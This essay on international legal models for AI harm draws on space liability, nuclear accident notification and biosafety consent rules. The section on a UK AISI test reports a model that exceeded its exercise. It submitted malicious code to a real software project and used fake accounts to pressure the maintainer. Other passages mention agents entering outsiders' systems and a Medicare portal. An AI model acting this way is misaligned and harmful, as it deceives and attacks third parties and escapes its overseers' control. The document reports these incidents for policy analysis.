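A government that is liable for its companies has good reason to make them pay for the damage they cause. The Convention leaves this to national law, and governments mostly do it through the licence a company needs to launch. Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar note in *Responsibility in Space Law* that these licences often carry technical, financial or administrative conditions.

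Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 requires licence holders to reimburse the government for claims arising from their activities. Parliament provided for a cap on that duty in 2015. The United States has relied more on insurance. Under a scheme Congress set up in 1988, a launch company takes out insurance against the largest loss the regulator considers probable, up to $500 million for third-party claims. The government can pay claims above the insured amount, up to a second limit, if Congress votes the money.

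A government that accepted liability for AI developers could copy this. It might also use a law like the model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted for US states. The bill would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models even if they were not at fault, and they could not defend themselves by arguing that a model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill covers companies, not states, and the hacking of a single bank would probably not count as catastrophic. But a state that had compensated foreign victims of a catastrophe would have a basis for recovering the money from the developer.

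Insurance might not cover all the damage, though. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) supports the bill, arguing that one failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If so, the state would have to cover much of the cost. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether public money should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly serve the public.

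### Rockets and models

The strongest argument for borrowing the space rules is that they reduce what a victim has to prove. To show fault, Canada would have needed design documents that only the Soviet government held, and it had to wait months even for answers to basic questions. A bank in Barbados harmed by a foreign AI system would depend just as much on the developer for test results and safety records. Liability without fault makes such documents much less important. Private companies also lead both industries, and governments license, subsidise or buy from those companies, so a government could in principle answer for a private AI model as it can for a private rocket.

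But rockets are much easier to track than AI systems. Nelson puts the launch rate in 2025 at one every 28 hours, or a little over 300 a year. Radar can follow each of them, and states register what they put into orbit. The Soviet Union had notified the UN of Cosmos 954 two months before it fell, and one of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering on it. Even so, a company can launch satellites without its state's permission. In January 2018 the US start-up Swarm Technologies sent up four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The regulator fined the company $900,000, but only after the satellites were in orbit.

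Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI models, and one would be hard to maintain because users copy and alter open-weight models without telling anyone. Even if liability did not require proof of fault, the bank would need the developer's logs to show which model the agent ran on.

Some space lawyers doubt that the treaties are adequate for advanced AI, even in orbit. *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities* (2025) finds them inadequate there and favors general international law, which would mean returning to the rules that cause difficulties for Barbados.

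### Proposals to extend the rule

Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar, comes close to recommending the space rules for AI. He calls the Liability Convention "an interesting model", but notes that in most other fields states owe only due diligence. He proposes an international AI agency and a requirement that states keep every AI system traceable to an owner or other responsible party. Traceability is less ambitious than liability without fault, but such liability would not work without it.

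The legal scholar Samuel White makes this argument for cyberspace in the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025). He proposes that states should be responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from their territory, whether officials or private hackers carry them out. He wants to do without due diligence, but he also says the focus would be on whether the state had authorised or supervised the activity, or made real efforts to prevent it. A state that had made such efforts would presumably have a defence, which would make his proposal very close to a due diligence rule.

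Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), is more consistent about fault. She argues that liability can arise from the harm itself, without a breach of international law, and cites space objects as one precedent. But she applies this argument to cyber attacks that a state sponsors. Applying it to AI would require extending it to companies that a state merely hosts, which is a much larger step.

### The launching state of a model

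A treaty on AI would also have to settle which state pays. The obvious candidate is the developer's state. In McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, the space lawyer Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues that this state should answer under Article VI for AI made for use in space, because only it can effectively authorise and supervise the developer. The argument works equally well for a frontier model on the developer's own servers. (Wedenig adds that if the engineers work in several countries, several states may be responsible.)

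Space law's liability rule would work badly for open-weight AI models. A launching state remains liable even if its company sells the satellite in orbit, but a buyer can change a satellite only in limited ways, whereas users can retrain an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Under the same rule, China would be liable, without limit, for what an unrelated user in a third country did with a DeepSeek model. Its simplest protection would be to stop its companies from publishing models, and the countries that rely on free models would lose them.

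The state where a data centre stands is the nearest equivalent of the state that provides a launch site. Large data centres are easy to find, but the host government may not know what the machines are running. Developers could also move their servers to countries outside the treaty.

The user's state can at least prosecute a user who commits a crime, if anyone can identify that person. But if that state were liable, many countries that import AI systems would have to pay for the failures of American and Chinese products.

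The Liability Convention avoids such choices by making all the launching states jointly liable. This would help in a case that Tran describes, in which a South-East Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives wrong advice. The company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. With joint liability, a foreign patient's government could claim from either state. But a small country that hosted one data centre might then have to pay all the compensation and pursue the United States for its share, so few small countries would agree to such a rule.

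States would be more likely to accept a narrower rule, under which the developer's state is liable without fault only for models that its companies run on servers they control. Open-weight models would need a different rule. The United States and China would face most of the claims, but they might accept the narrower rule if each feared the other's systems enough. The superpowers were in a similar position in 1972, when each could expect the other's debris to land on its soil.

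If state A had accepted this narrower rule, Barbados would only have to prove that the agent caused the bank's loss. State A would owe compensation even if its regulator had done everything right, unless the bank had been grossly negligent. State A could then recover the money from the developer. If state A refused to pay, a claims commission like the one in the 1972 convention could only recommend payment, unless both governments had agreed to be bound by its decision.

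## Nuclear accidents: warning other states, and the US-China channel for AI incidents

The Soviet Union did not warn Canada in 1978 that a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor was coming down, and it did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Governments responded to Chernobyl with a treaty on warning each other about nuclear accidents. States accept a duty to warn more readily than a duty to pay because it is a much lighter burden. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI.

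### Chernobyl and the treaties of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The plant's managers suspected a leak there and evacuated staff, but other Swedish stations then reported similar readings. The wind and the mix of radioactive elements pointed to a Soviet reactor. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences about a damaged reactor, with no radiation figures.

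The delay mattered because some of the danger was brief and avoidable. Half of any radioactive iodine decays in eight days, and a government that knows the iodine is coming can keep cows indoors and stop the sale of fresh milk.

No treaty obliged Moscow to tell anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the civil use of nuclear energy, had published guidelines on cross-border warnings in 1985. They were not binding, but they gave negotiators a text to start from. Experts met in Vienna in July and August 1986. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention on assistance. The Soviet Union signed both that day.

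A state must notify others when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty applies to facilities and activities of the state and of companies under its jurisdiction or control. These include reactors, fuel and waste plants, transport, and the power sources of satellites like Cosmos 954. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they wish.

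The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected what happened, when and where. The IAEA informs its other members. The state must then supply what it knows about the accident's cause and likely course, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective steps. It must also send updates, answer questions from affected states, and keep a contact point staffed around the clock.

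Much of this depends on the judgement of the state that had the accident. The convention sets no radiation level above which a release counts as significant, and it doesn't define "forthwith" in hours. No one inspects the plant to check the report. A government that decides, honestly or not, that its release is harmless abroad can keep quiet without openly breaking the rule.

The assistance convention imposes even weaker obligations. A state can ask other parties or the IAEA for help, even if the accident happened outside its territory. Parties that receive a request must promptly say whether they can help, but they may refuse, and they may charge for any help they give.

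### How the duty has worked since

After the tsunami of March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan was in touch with the IAEA within hours and kept reporting. But in April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan maintained that the discharge posed no significant risk to its neighbours. The convention sets no numerical threshold for significant risk that South Korea could have used to dispute this.

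A worse case came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No government had reported an accident. The IAEA asked its members whether they knew of a source, and none said yes. European scientists later traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, Mayak. Russia denied the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached western Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it owed countries there no notice even if the ruthenium came from Russia.

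Neither convention covers compensation for the accident itself, and the Soviet Union paid none to other states after Chernobyl. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from contaminated uplands, on some farms until 2012, and Sami herders in Sweden had to throw away reindeer meat. The farmers and herders were compensated by their own governments. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the nuclear liability treaties then in force, and it maintained that many of the precautions taken by other states had been unnecessary. No state brought a formal claim. Canada, which could invoke the Liability Convention, had earlier obtained C$3 million from the Soviet Union for a far smaller accident.

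Still, the 1986 convention made it harder for states to justify not reporting an accident. Countries could also rely on Europe's radiation detectors, which alerted Sweden to Chernobyl and Europe to the ruthenium without any help from the state concerned. AI incidents may leave no such trace for outsiders to find, and even Australia's own systems failed to detect OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal.

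### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China discussed AI guardrails at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the aim at that stage was a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and each side published its own list of results.

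The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says in three sentences that the countries have established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, will hold the next exchange by November, and have agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version is nearly identical but uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

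"SI" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it. A treaty lawyer would want the point settled, because superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people, and an agent that breaks into a statistics website would be unlikely to meet that definition.

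Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. The only public hint of a threshold is in a Hungarian news report, Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), which mentions earlier talks about incidents that reach the level of national security.

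In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the American side, said he expected a direct channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. "Promptly" and "serious" are about as open to interpretation as the wording of the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. A week later, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

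Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the arrangement as an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September wording, and said it was unclear what the mechanism would cover or how it would work. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this. By early December, neither government had announced that the notification channel was working. The presidents are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

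The channel may also be fragile. The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China has cut off similar contacts before. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings on naval and air safety stopped in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Under the 1986 convention, a state can at least send a warning through the IAEA, even if its relations with the recipient are poor.

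Even if the channel works, the other side has to believe the messages sent over it. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He sees no clear way for either government to assure the other that this was not an attack. A government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident, so the notice has to include information the recipient can check.

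In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the promise covers unexplained incidents, a government has to notify the other before it understands what happened. An AI agreement would need the same rule, because the developer may take weeks to work out why an agent acted as it did.

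### A test that reached real people

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows what such a notice would have to contain. According to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

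Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, caused most of the trouble. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off, and that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said in its first report that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

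Suppose the maintainer lived in a third country and Britain had to notify that country's government on the afternoon of 28 July. Britain could send a short first message naming the model, its developer and the body running it, and giving the times. Britain would also explain that this was a test with safeguards off, that nobody had told the agent to attack outsiders, and that the institute had stopped it. A worried government would most need these facts to rule out an attack.

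The next message would have to help the recipient look for damage. A nuclear notice describes the make-up of a radioactive release so that other countries know what to measure. An AI notice would list the accounts and network addresses the agent used, the systems and people it approached, and a way to recognise the code it tried to plant. It should also state whether anything from the agent might remain on other systems, such as a file that somebody opened or code that another project copied. Some of this information would help criminals if made public, so part of the notice would have to be confidential, which the 1986 convention allows.

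The recipient could check such a notice against its own records. If the listed addresses appear in the maintainer's logs at the stated times, and the logs show nothing else suspicious, the claim of an accident becomes more believable. A careful attacker could still prepare a cover story, but a false notice would have to match evidence that the sender does not control.

Updates matter for AI incidents because a first search can miss some of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute went back through about 40,000 old test transcripts for behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three. The fourth dated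 from January 2026 but was found only in August, when the company was assembling records for an outside evaluator.

It is less clear which government should send the notice. The 1986 rule points to the state with jurisdiction or control over the activity, which here is Britain because the institute ran the test. Bessent's phrase about a nation's "own models" points to the United States, whose government had no part in the test. A sensible treaty would probably require the state where the operator is based to give the first warning, and the developer's state to find out whether the model is doing the same thing for other customers. Britain would also have reason to take care because the institute is part of its government, so a foreign victim could attribute the test to the state more easily than Barbados can attribute a private customer's conduct to one.

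### Which incidents to report

A national security threshold would exclude the UK test and most likely the Medicare break-in, since nobody was hurt and little or nothing was lost in either. Yet other governments can learn what to guard against from these incidents. An actual harm threshold has the same defect, because the malicious code in the UK test did no damage thanks to one person who looked at it carefully.

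A very low reporting threshold would not work either. If states had to report every automated probe by a foreign agent, the 16,500 scans against the United Nations alone would have kept the line busy for months, and officials would soon stop reading the messages.

Public health has a better model than nuclear safety for warning other states about AI incidents. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a disease event if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

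An AI version could ask whether the harm was serious or could easily have been, whether the agent acted without instructions, whether the same fault could recur in other countries, and whether a foreign government might mistake the event for an attack. If two yes answers required notification, states would have to report both the UK test and the Medicare break-in, because in each the agent acted without instructions and the same model could do it again elsewhere. The police would usually handle the case of an ordinary criminal who directs an agent at a shop's website. The questions still require judgement, but a government that answered no to all of them about a break-in at a foreign ministry would struggle to defend those answers later.

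The leaders of two nuclear powers do not need to hear about every case that meets this test. A crisis line could be reserved for events that might look like an attack, while testing institutes and cybersecurity agencies share reports of the rest. Nuclear regulators already do something similar. Alongside the 1986 convention, they rate events on a scale from 0 to 7 and share reports on lesser faults so that other plants can learn from them.

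A deadline for warning other states also matters, but the recent cases suggest that it should not run only from when somebody happens to notice the incident. AISI found its incident within days and published it a week later, on 4 August, the day Liu and Gold (2026) reported it in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare break-in. If the rule had required a warning within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have received one in August instead of September, but the agent had been inside the portal in June. To warn sooner, a state would have to make its developers monitor agents while they run, or at least review the agents' records at fixed intervals.

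A 2022 EU cybersecurity directive requires operators of important services to report incidents in stages, since they may not have all the facts at first. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Where relevant, they must say in the early warning whether the incident could affect other countries.

### Reasons to stay silent

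A government that reports an AI incident reveals something about what its models can do. After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. From a detailed account of the UK test, Beijing would learn how far a restricted American model can get by itself, and China would have the same worry about revealing what its own systems can do. If the agent behind an incident belonged to an intelligence service, the government probably wouldn't report the incident at all.

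Reporting can also hurt the state that does it. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The first state to report a dangerous fault in its AI models might see other countries block its products, while a competitor with the same fault says nothing.

A company's main fear is probably being sued. A notice gives the date, the model and the victim, which is most of what a claimant needs to sue. Unauthorised access to a computer is also a crime in many countries, so engineers may worry that they could be prosecuted as well as the company.

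Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report safety mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI treaty could similarly provide that a notice is not an admission of liability and that courts may not use it as evidence. The victim should still be able to get the underlying logs and claim compensation, because otherwise developers could avoid paying for harm by reporting it.

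Protection will not persuade a company to report an incident if it expects never to be found out. Penalties for concealment would help, as would legal protection for employees who report what their employer has hidden. Courts and arbitrators could also treat a prompt warning as evidence of due diligence and a long silence as evidence against it.

Outside detection would probably help the most. States could require agents to identify themselves to the systems they visit, and could set up decoy servers that record intruders. A rogue agent might evade both. An international body could still act on a victim's suspicions, just as the World Health Organization can respond to unofficial reports of an outbreak by asking the government concerned to verify them. A developer that knows it might face such an inquiry has more reason to check its records beforehand.

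### Warning the bank

In the Barbados case, a warning is most useful if it arrives while the agent is still active. Suppose the developer spots the break-in on the first night and must immediately tell state A's regulator, and state A must then immediately tell Barbados. The bank could block outgoing payments, change its passwords and save its logs before the loss grows. The developer's report would also mean that state A knew about the break-in, as a Corfu Channel claim requires.

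If the developer finds the break-in two months later, as OpenAI did with Medicare, the money will probably be gone. The notice would still help the bank trace its loss to the agent. State B would need a copy too, so its police could secure the customer's records.

The US-China channel would not help Barbados. If state A were the United States, it could report the incident to China without telling Barbados, whose bank had lost the money. Barbados would need a treaty open to all states, a central body like the IAEA to pass on warnings, and its own contact office staffed day and night. It might also need foreign experts to examine the bank's systems. It could request them under terms like those of the 1986 assistance convention, but other states could refuse or charge for their help.

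## Trade in modified organisms: consent before import

Unlike the warning duties that followed Chernobyl, which apply once something has gone wrong, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety applies beforehand. This treaty, adopted in 2000, lets a country examine and refuse certain genetically modified organisms before they cross its border. A similar AI treaty would let Barbados decide which foreign models companies may sell there, and on what terms.

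### Seeds and models

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) covers "living modified organisms", which are living things with a new combination of genes created through modern biotechnology. A modified plant can scatter seed or cross with wild relatives far from the field where it grows.

Private companies make most of these organisms. Governments disagreed about how dangerous they were. The United States, Canada, Argentina and other grain exporters saw modified crops as ordinary farm goods and wanted few obstacles to trade. Most developing countries wanted the right to refuse them. The talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1999 and succeeded in Montreal the next year.

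AI models also come from private companies in a few exporting countries, and they also spread, though usually because people copy them.

### How a country gives or refuses consent

The main procedure, "advance informed agreement", applies before the first shipment of an organism that the importer will release into the environment, such as seed for planting.

The exporting state must notify the importing state's authority in writing, or require the exporter to do so. The notice describes the organism, the genetic change, the intended use and safe handling, and includes an existing risk assessment. It also gives the organism's legal status in the exporting state and the reasons for any ban there. The exporting state's law must require the exporter to provide accurate information.

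The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receipt to decide. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also extend the deadline or ask for more information, which stops the clock. It must give reasons for anything except unconditional approval. Silence does not count as consent, so an exporter who hears nothing has to wait. (An importing state can choose to let a shipment go ahead after 90 days without written consent.)

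The decision must rest on a risk assessment. The importing state must ensure that one is done, but it can require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. Assessors identify which new traits could cause harm where the organism will live, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with the risks of the unmodified organism. The importing state may refuse the import even if the science is uncertain. Precaution has a firmer legal basis here than in the argument that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, because the treaty specifies what it permits.

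The importing state can change its decision whenever new scientific information appears, but it must give the exporter its reasons within 30 days. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review and must get an answer within 90 days.

### Grain, escapes and damage

Exporting countries obtained a lighter procedure for grain intended for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up much of the trade. A state that approves such a crop for use at home must post the decision within 15 days on the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database. Other countries then apply their own import laws. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will decide within 270 days, after a risk assessment. The procedure depends on intended use, but a farmer can plant maize that was imported for milling. AI has the same problem, since a customer can connect a model sold as a chatbot to tools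 and run it as an agent.

The Clearing-House also holds national laws, import decisions and summaries of risk assessments, so a small country can read what larger ones concluded before it starts its own assessment.

Under Article 17, a state that learns of a release under its jurisdiction must warn other countries, including those outside the treaty, as soon as it knows that the organism may spread to them and is likely to do significant harm to biodiversity there. The warning should describe the organism, the estimated quantity, the circumstances of the release and possible ways to manage the risk. The state must also consult the affected countries immediately. But as with nuclear accidents, the state where the release occurred judges whether the harm is likely to be significant.

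Governments could not agree on liability rules in 2000 and promised to try to finish them within four years of the first meeting, held in 2004. They adopted a supplement in October 2010, and it entered into force in March 2018. Under the supplement, a national authority identifies who is responsible for damage to biodiversity and requires that operator to contain and repair the damage. If the operator does nothing, the authority can do the work and recover the cost. National law determines whether the operator is the developer, the exporter, the importer or someone else who controlled the organism. Unlike space law, the supplement does not make states pay for damage their companies cause. It has 55 parties, not including China or Barbados, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*.

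### The exporters who stayed out

The Protocol has 173 parties, including the EU, China, Brazil and Barbados. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia are not parties, although Canada and Argentina signed it. Only parties to the parent Convention on Biological Diversity can join. The United States signed that convention in 1993 but never ratified it, according to AMPEID's *United States of America*.

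American exporters still have to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. But the US government has no duty under the Protocol to notify an importing state or to warn anyone if a modified organism escapes. The Protocol also does not ban trade with countries that haven't joined, whereas the ozone treaty does so for some goods.

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the European Communities, the part of the EU that handled trade, complaining that it had stopped approving modified crops. The Europeans "categorically denied" that a moratorium existed, but a WTO panel found that they had applied one from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* reports that the panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products.

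The panel also ruled against nine bans that six European countries had imposed on particular crops. The law professor Sungjoon Cho explains why in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, written for the American Society of International Law. WTO rules allow provisional bans when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment. European scientific committees had already assessed these crops, so the governments could not rely on that exception.

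The Europeans cited the Protocol in defence of the national bans. The panel replied that it had to take another treaty into account only if that treaty applied between the parties to the dispute, and none of the three complainants had joined the Protocol. It also declined to decide whether precaution is a general principle of law. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a commentary on the ruling, points out that the panel would use even an applicable treaty only to choose between permissible readings of WTO law.

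The ruling gives countries a reason to stay out of treaties like the Cartagena Protocol. A legal article reprinted in GMWatch's *WTO case and the Cartagena Protocol* (2006) suggests that countries could limit their exposure to other countries' trade restrictions by not joining such treaties. If the United States stayed out of an AI consent treaty, an importing country that blocked an American model might be unable to rely on that treaty in a trade dispute.

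### What an importer of AI would need to know

An AI notice could follow the biosafety one fairly closely. It would identify the developer and the model version, and describe what the model can do, which safeguards it has and how to shut it off. It would include test results, especially on unprompted hacking, a list of known incidents, and the reasons for any restrictions the home government had placed on the model. Developers would want to keep much of this secret. The Protocol protects trade secrets, but any emergency plans and a summary of the risk assessment cannot be confidential.

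Few importing countries could do the testing themselves. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes figures from the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, that put the number of computer incident response teams at 500 in rich countries and six in low-income countries. Biosafety had a similar problem. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, helped more than 130 countries draw up biosafety frameworks, but its evaluation office, the GEF IEO, found the projects under-resourced. Almost all of the Protocol's parties have since gained permanent biosafety staff, according to a decision from their tenth meeting published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, though testing a frontier model would require much more capacity than that.

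A small state could instead require the developer to pay for an independent test. The state could then read the assessments of bodies such as AISI and check only what is particular to its own population, such as its languages. Berliner Zeitung reports that Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said at Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Bajan, the creole of Barbados, and a laboratory in California is unlikely to test for that.

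Caribbean states could share the work. Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's minister for science and technology, wants a common AI framework for the Caribbean Community. He argues in the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026) that one joint position counts for more than 15 separate ones. The UN has a network of 27 AI competence centres, and Guterres has proposed a fund with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

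The deadlines would be harder to copy. A modified maize variety may be on the market for a decade, while a developer may replace an AI model before 270 days have passed. Importing countries would probably have to approve a developer and its testing methods, and examine a new version closely only if its abilities had changed a lot. Tests also go out of date. The campaign group Third World Network complains that risk assessment methods for modified organisms were largely designed for land crops and leave gaps for newer kinds. Tests written for chatbots leave similar gaps when applied to agents, and no test can reliably find a function that somebody has hidden.

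### Mottley's off switch

Mottley wants an off switch as a condition of sale. The closest equivalent in the Protocol is the right to change an import decision. That right stops the next shipment of seed, but plants already in the ground keep growing. An off switch would work better on a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer could close every Barbadian account within minutes.

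In July 2026, Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reported that some US lawmakers also wanted their government to be able to order the rapid shutdown of AI tools that may threaten the public. Such an order could stop an American model for all its users, whereas Mottley's condition would cover only what the developer sells to Barbados.

The contract would have to settle who may use the switch, on what grounds, and whether the developer must comply before contesting an order. If hospitals and banks relied on the model, switching it off could do more damage than the fault. The government would need the power to suspend one function or one customer's access, and essential services would need a way to carry on without the model. Governments could also abuse the switch, as some already cut off the internet during elections. A short time limit and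 court review would reduce that risk.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer that disliked the condition could decline to sell there. Developers would have more reason to accept the condition if the whole Caribbean Community, or a larger group of importing states, wrote it into their contracts.

### Models that nobody can recall

Recalling a modified organism is difficult but possible. In 2000, campaigners found taco shells containing traces of StarLink, a modified maize that US regulators had approved only for animal feed and industrial use. Farmers had planted it on less than 1% of US maize land, yet companies recalled about 300 food products and grain handlers kept testing for it for years. StarLink largely disappeared because the maker stopped selling the seed and a cheap test could detect its protein.

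The Protocol allows a country to ask the state of origin to take back or destroy an illegal shipment. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model in this way, because destroying one copy leaves all the others in place. Models can also be copied faster than crops can be grown, and an altered copy may no longer match the original.

Requiring consent before import would fail for AI models published online. A model can look like any other large download to a network operator, and people in Barbados, for example, could be running it before an official there had read the import notice. Requiring every country's consent before publication would let one country deny the model to all the others, but without that requirement, a country's refusal would do very little to keep the model out.

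Barbados could still control some uses. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people who use them run them on rented machines. Barbados could license the hosting companies that serve its residents and order them to stop running a dangerous version. This would not stop a user with enough hardware at home, or a foreign host that ignored the order. Barbados could also require hosting companies to install the developer's repairs, although the faulty version would remain available elsewhere.

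Public procurement is probably the strongest tool. A government decides which AI systems its tax office and hospitals use, and it can insist on a supplier who will maintain an open-weight model and remove it on request. Its financial regulator can require the same of banks.

### Protectionism and slower access

Exporters would object that consent rules are disguised protectionism. European governments held up American crops for years while denying it, and a country with its own AI industry could stall foreign models in the same way. But *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, by the advocacy group researchers Lim and Lim (2006), argues that the WTO panel left countries free to regulate strictly and even to refuse a product. On their reading, the panel faulted Europe only for not applying its own rules properly.

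This reading of the ruling is fair, and it suggests how to guard against abuse. A government should assess each model, publish its reasons, meet its deadlines and hold local models to the same standard. An AI treaty should also permit refusal only on narrow grounds. The Protocol lets governments weigh some social and economic effects, particularly on indigenous and local communities. But if an AI treaty let them refuse a model because it might put people out of work, they could justify almost any refusal.

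WTO law would apply somewhat differently to AI. The crop dispute was decided under an agreement about food safety and plant and animal health, but access to a model on a foreign server is more like a service. WTO rules on services restrict a government mainly in the sectors it has agreed to open, and they allow exceptions for public order and security.

The harm caused by delay is a more serious objection for poor countries. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize that the United States had sent as food aid, while millions of Zambians were short of food. A country that spends nine months studying a medical model may also lose patients whom the model would have helped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needs to spread faster in the global South, though he acknowledged that it sometimes moves faster than safety.

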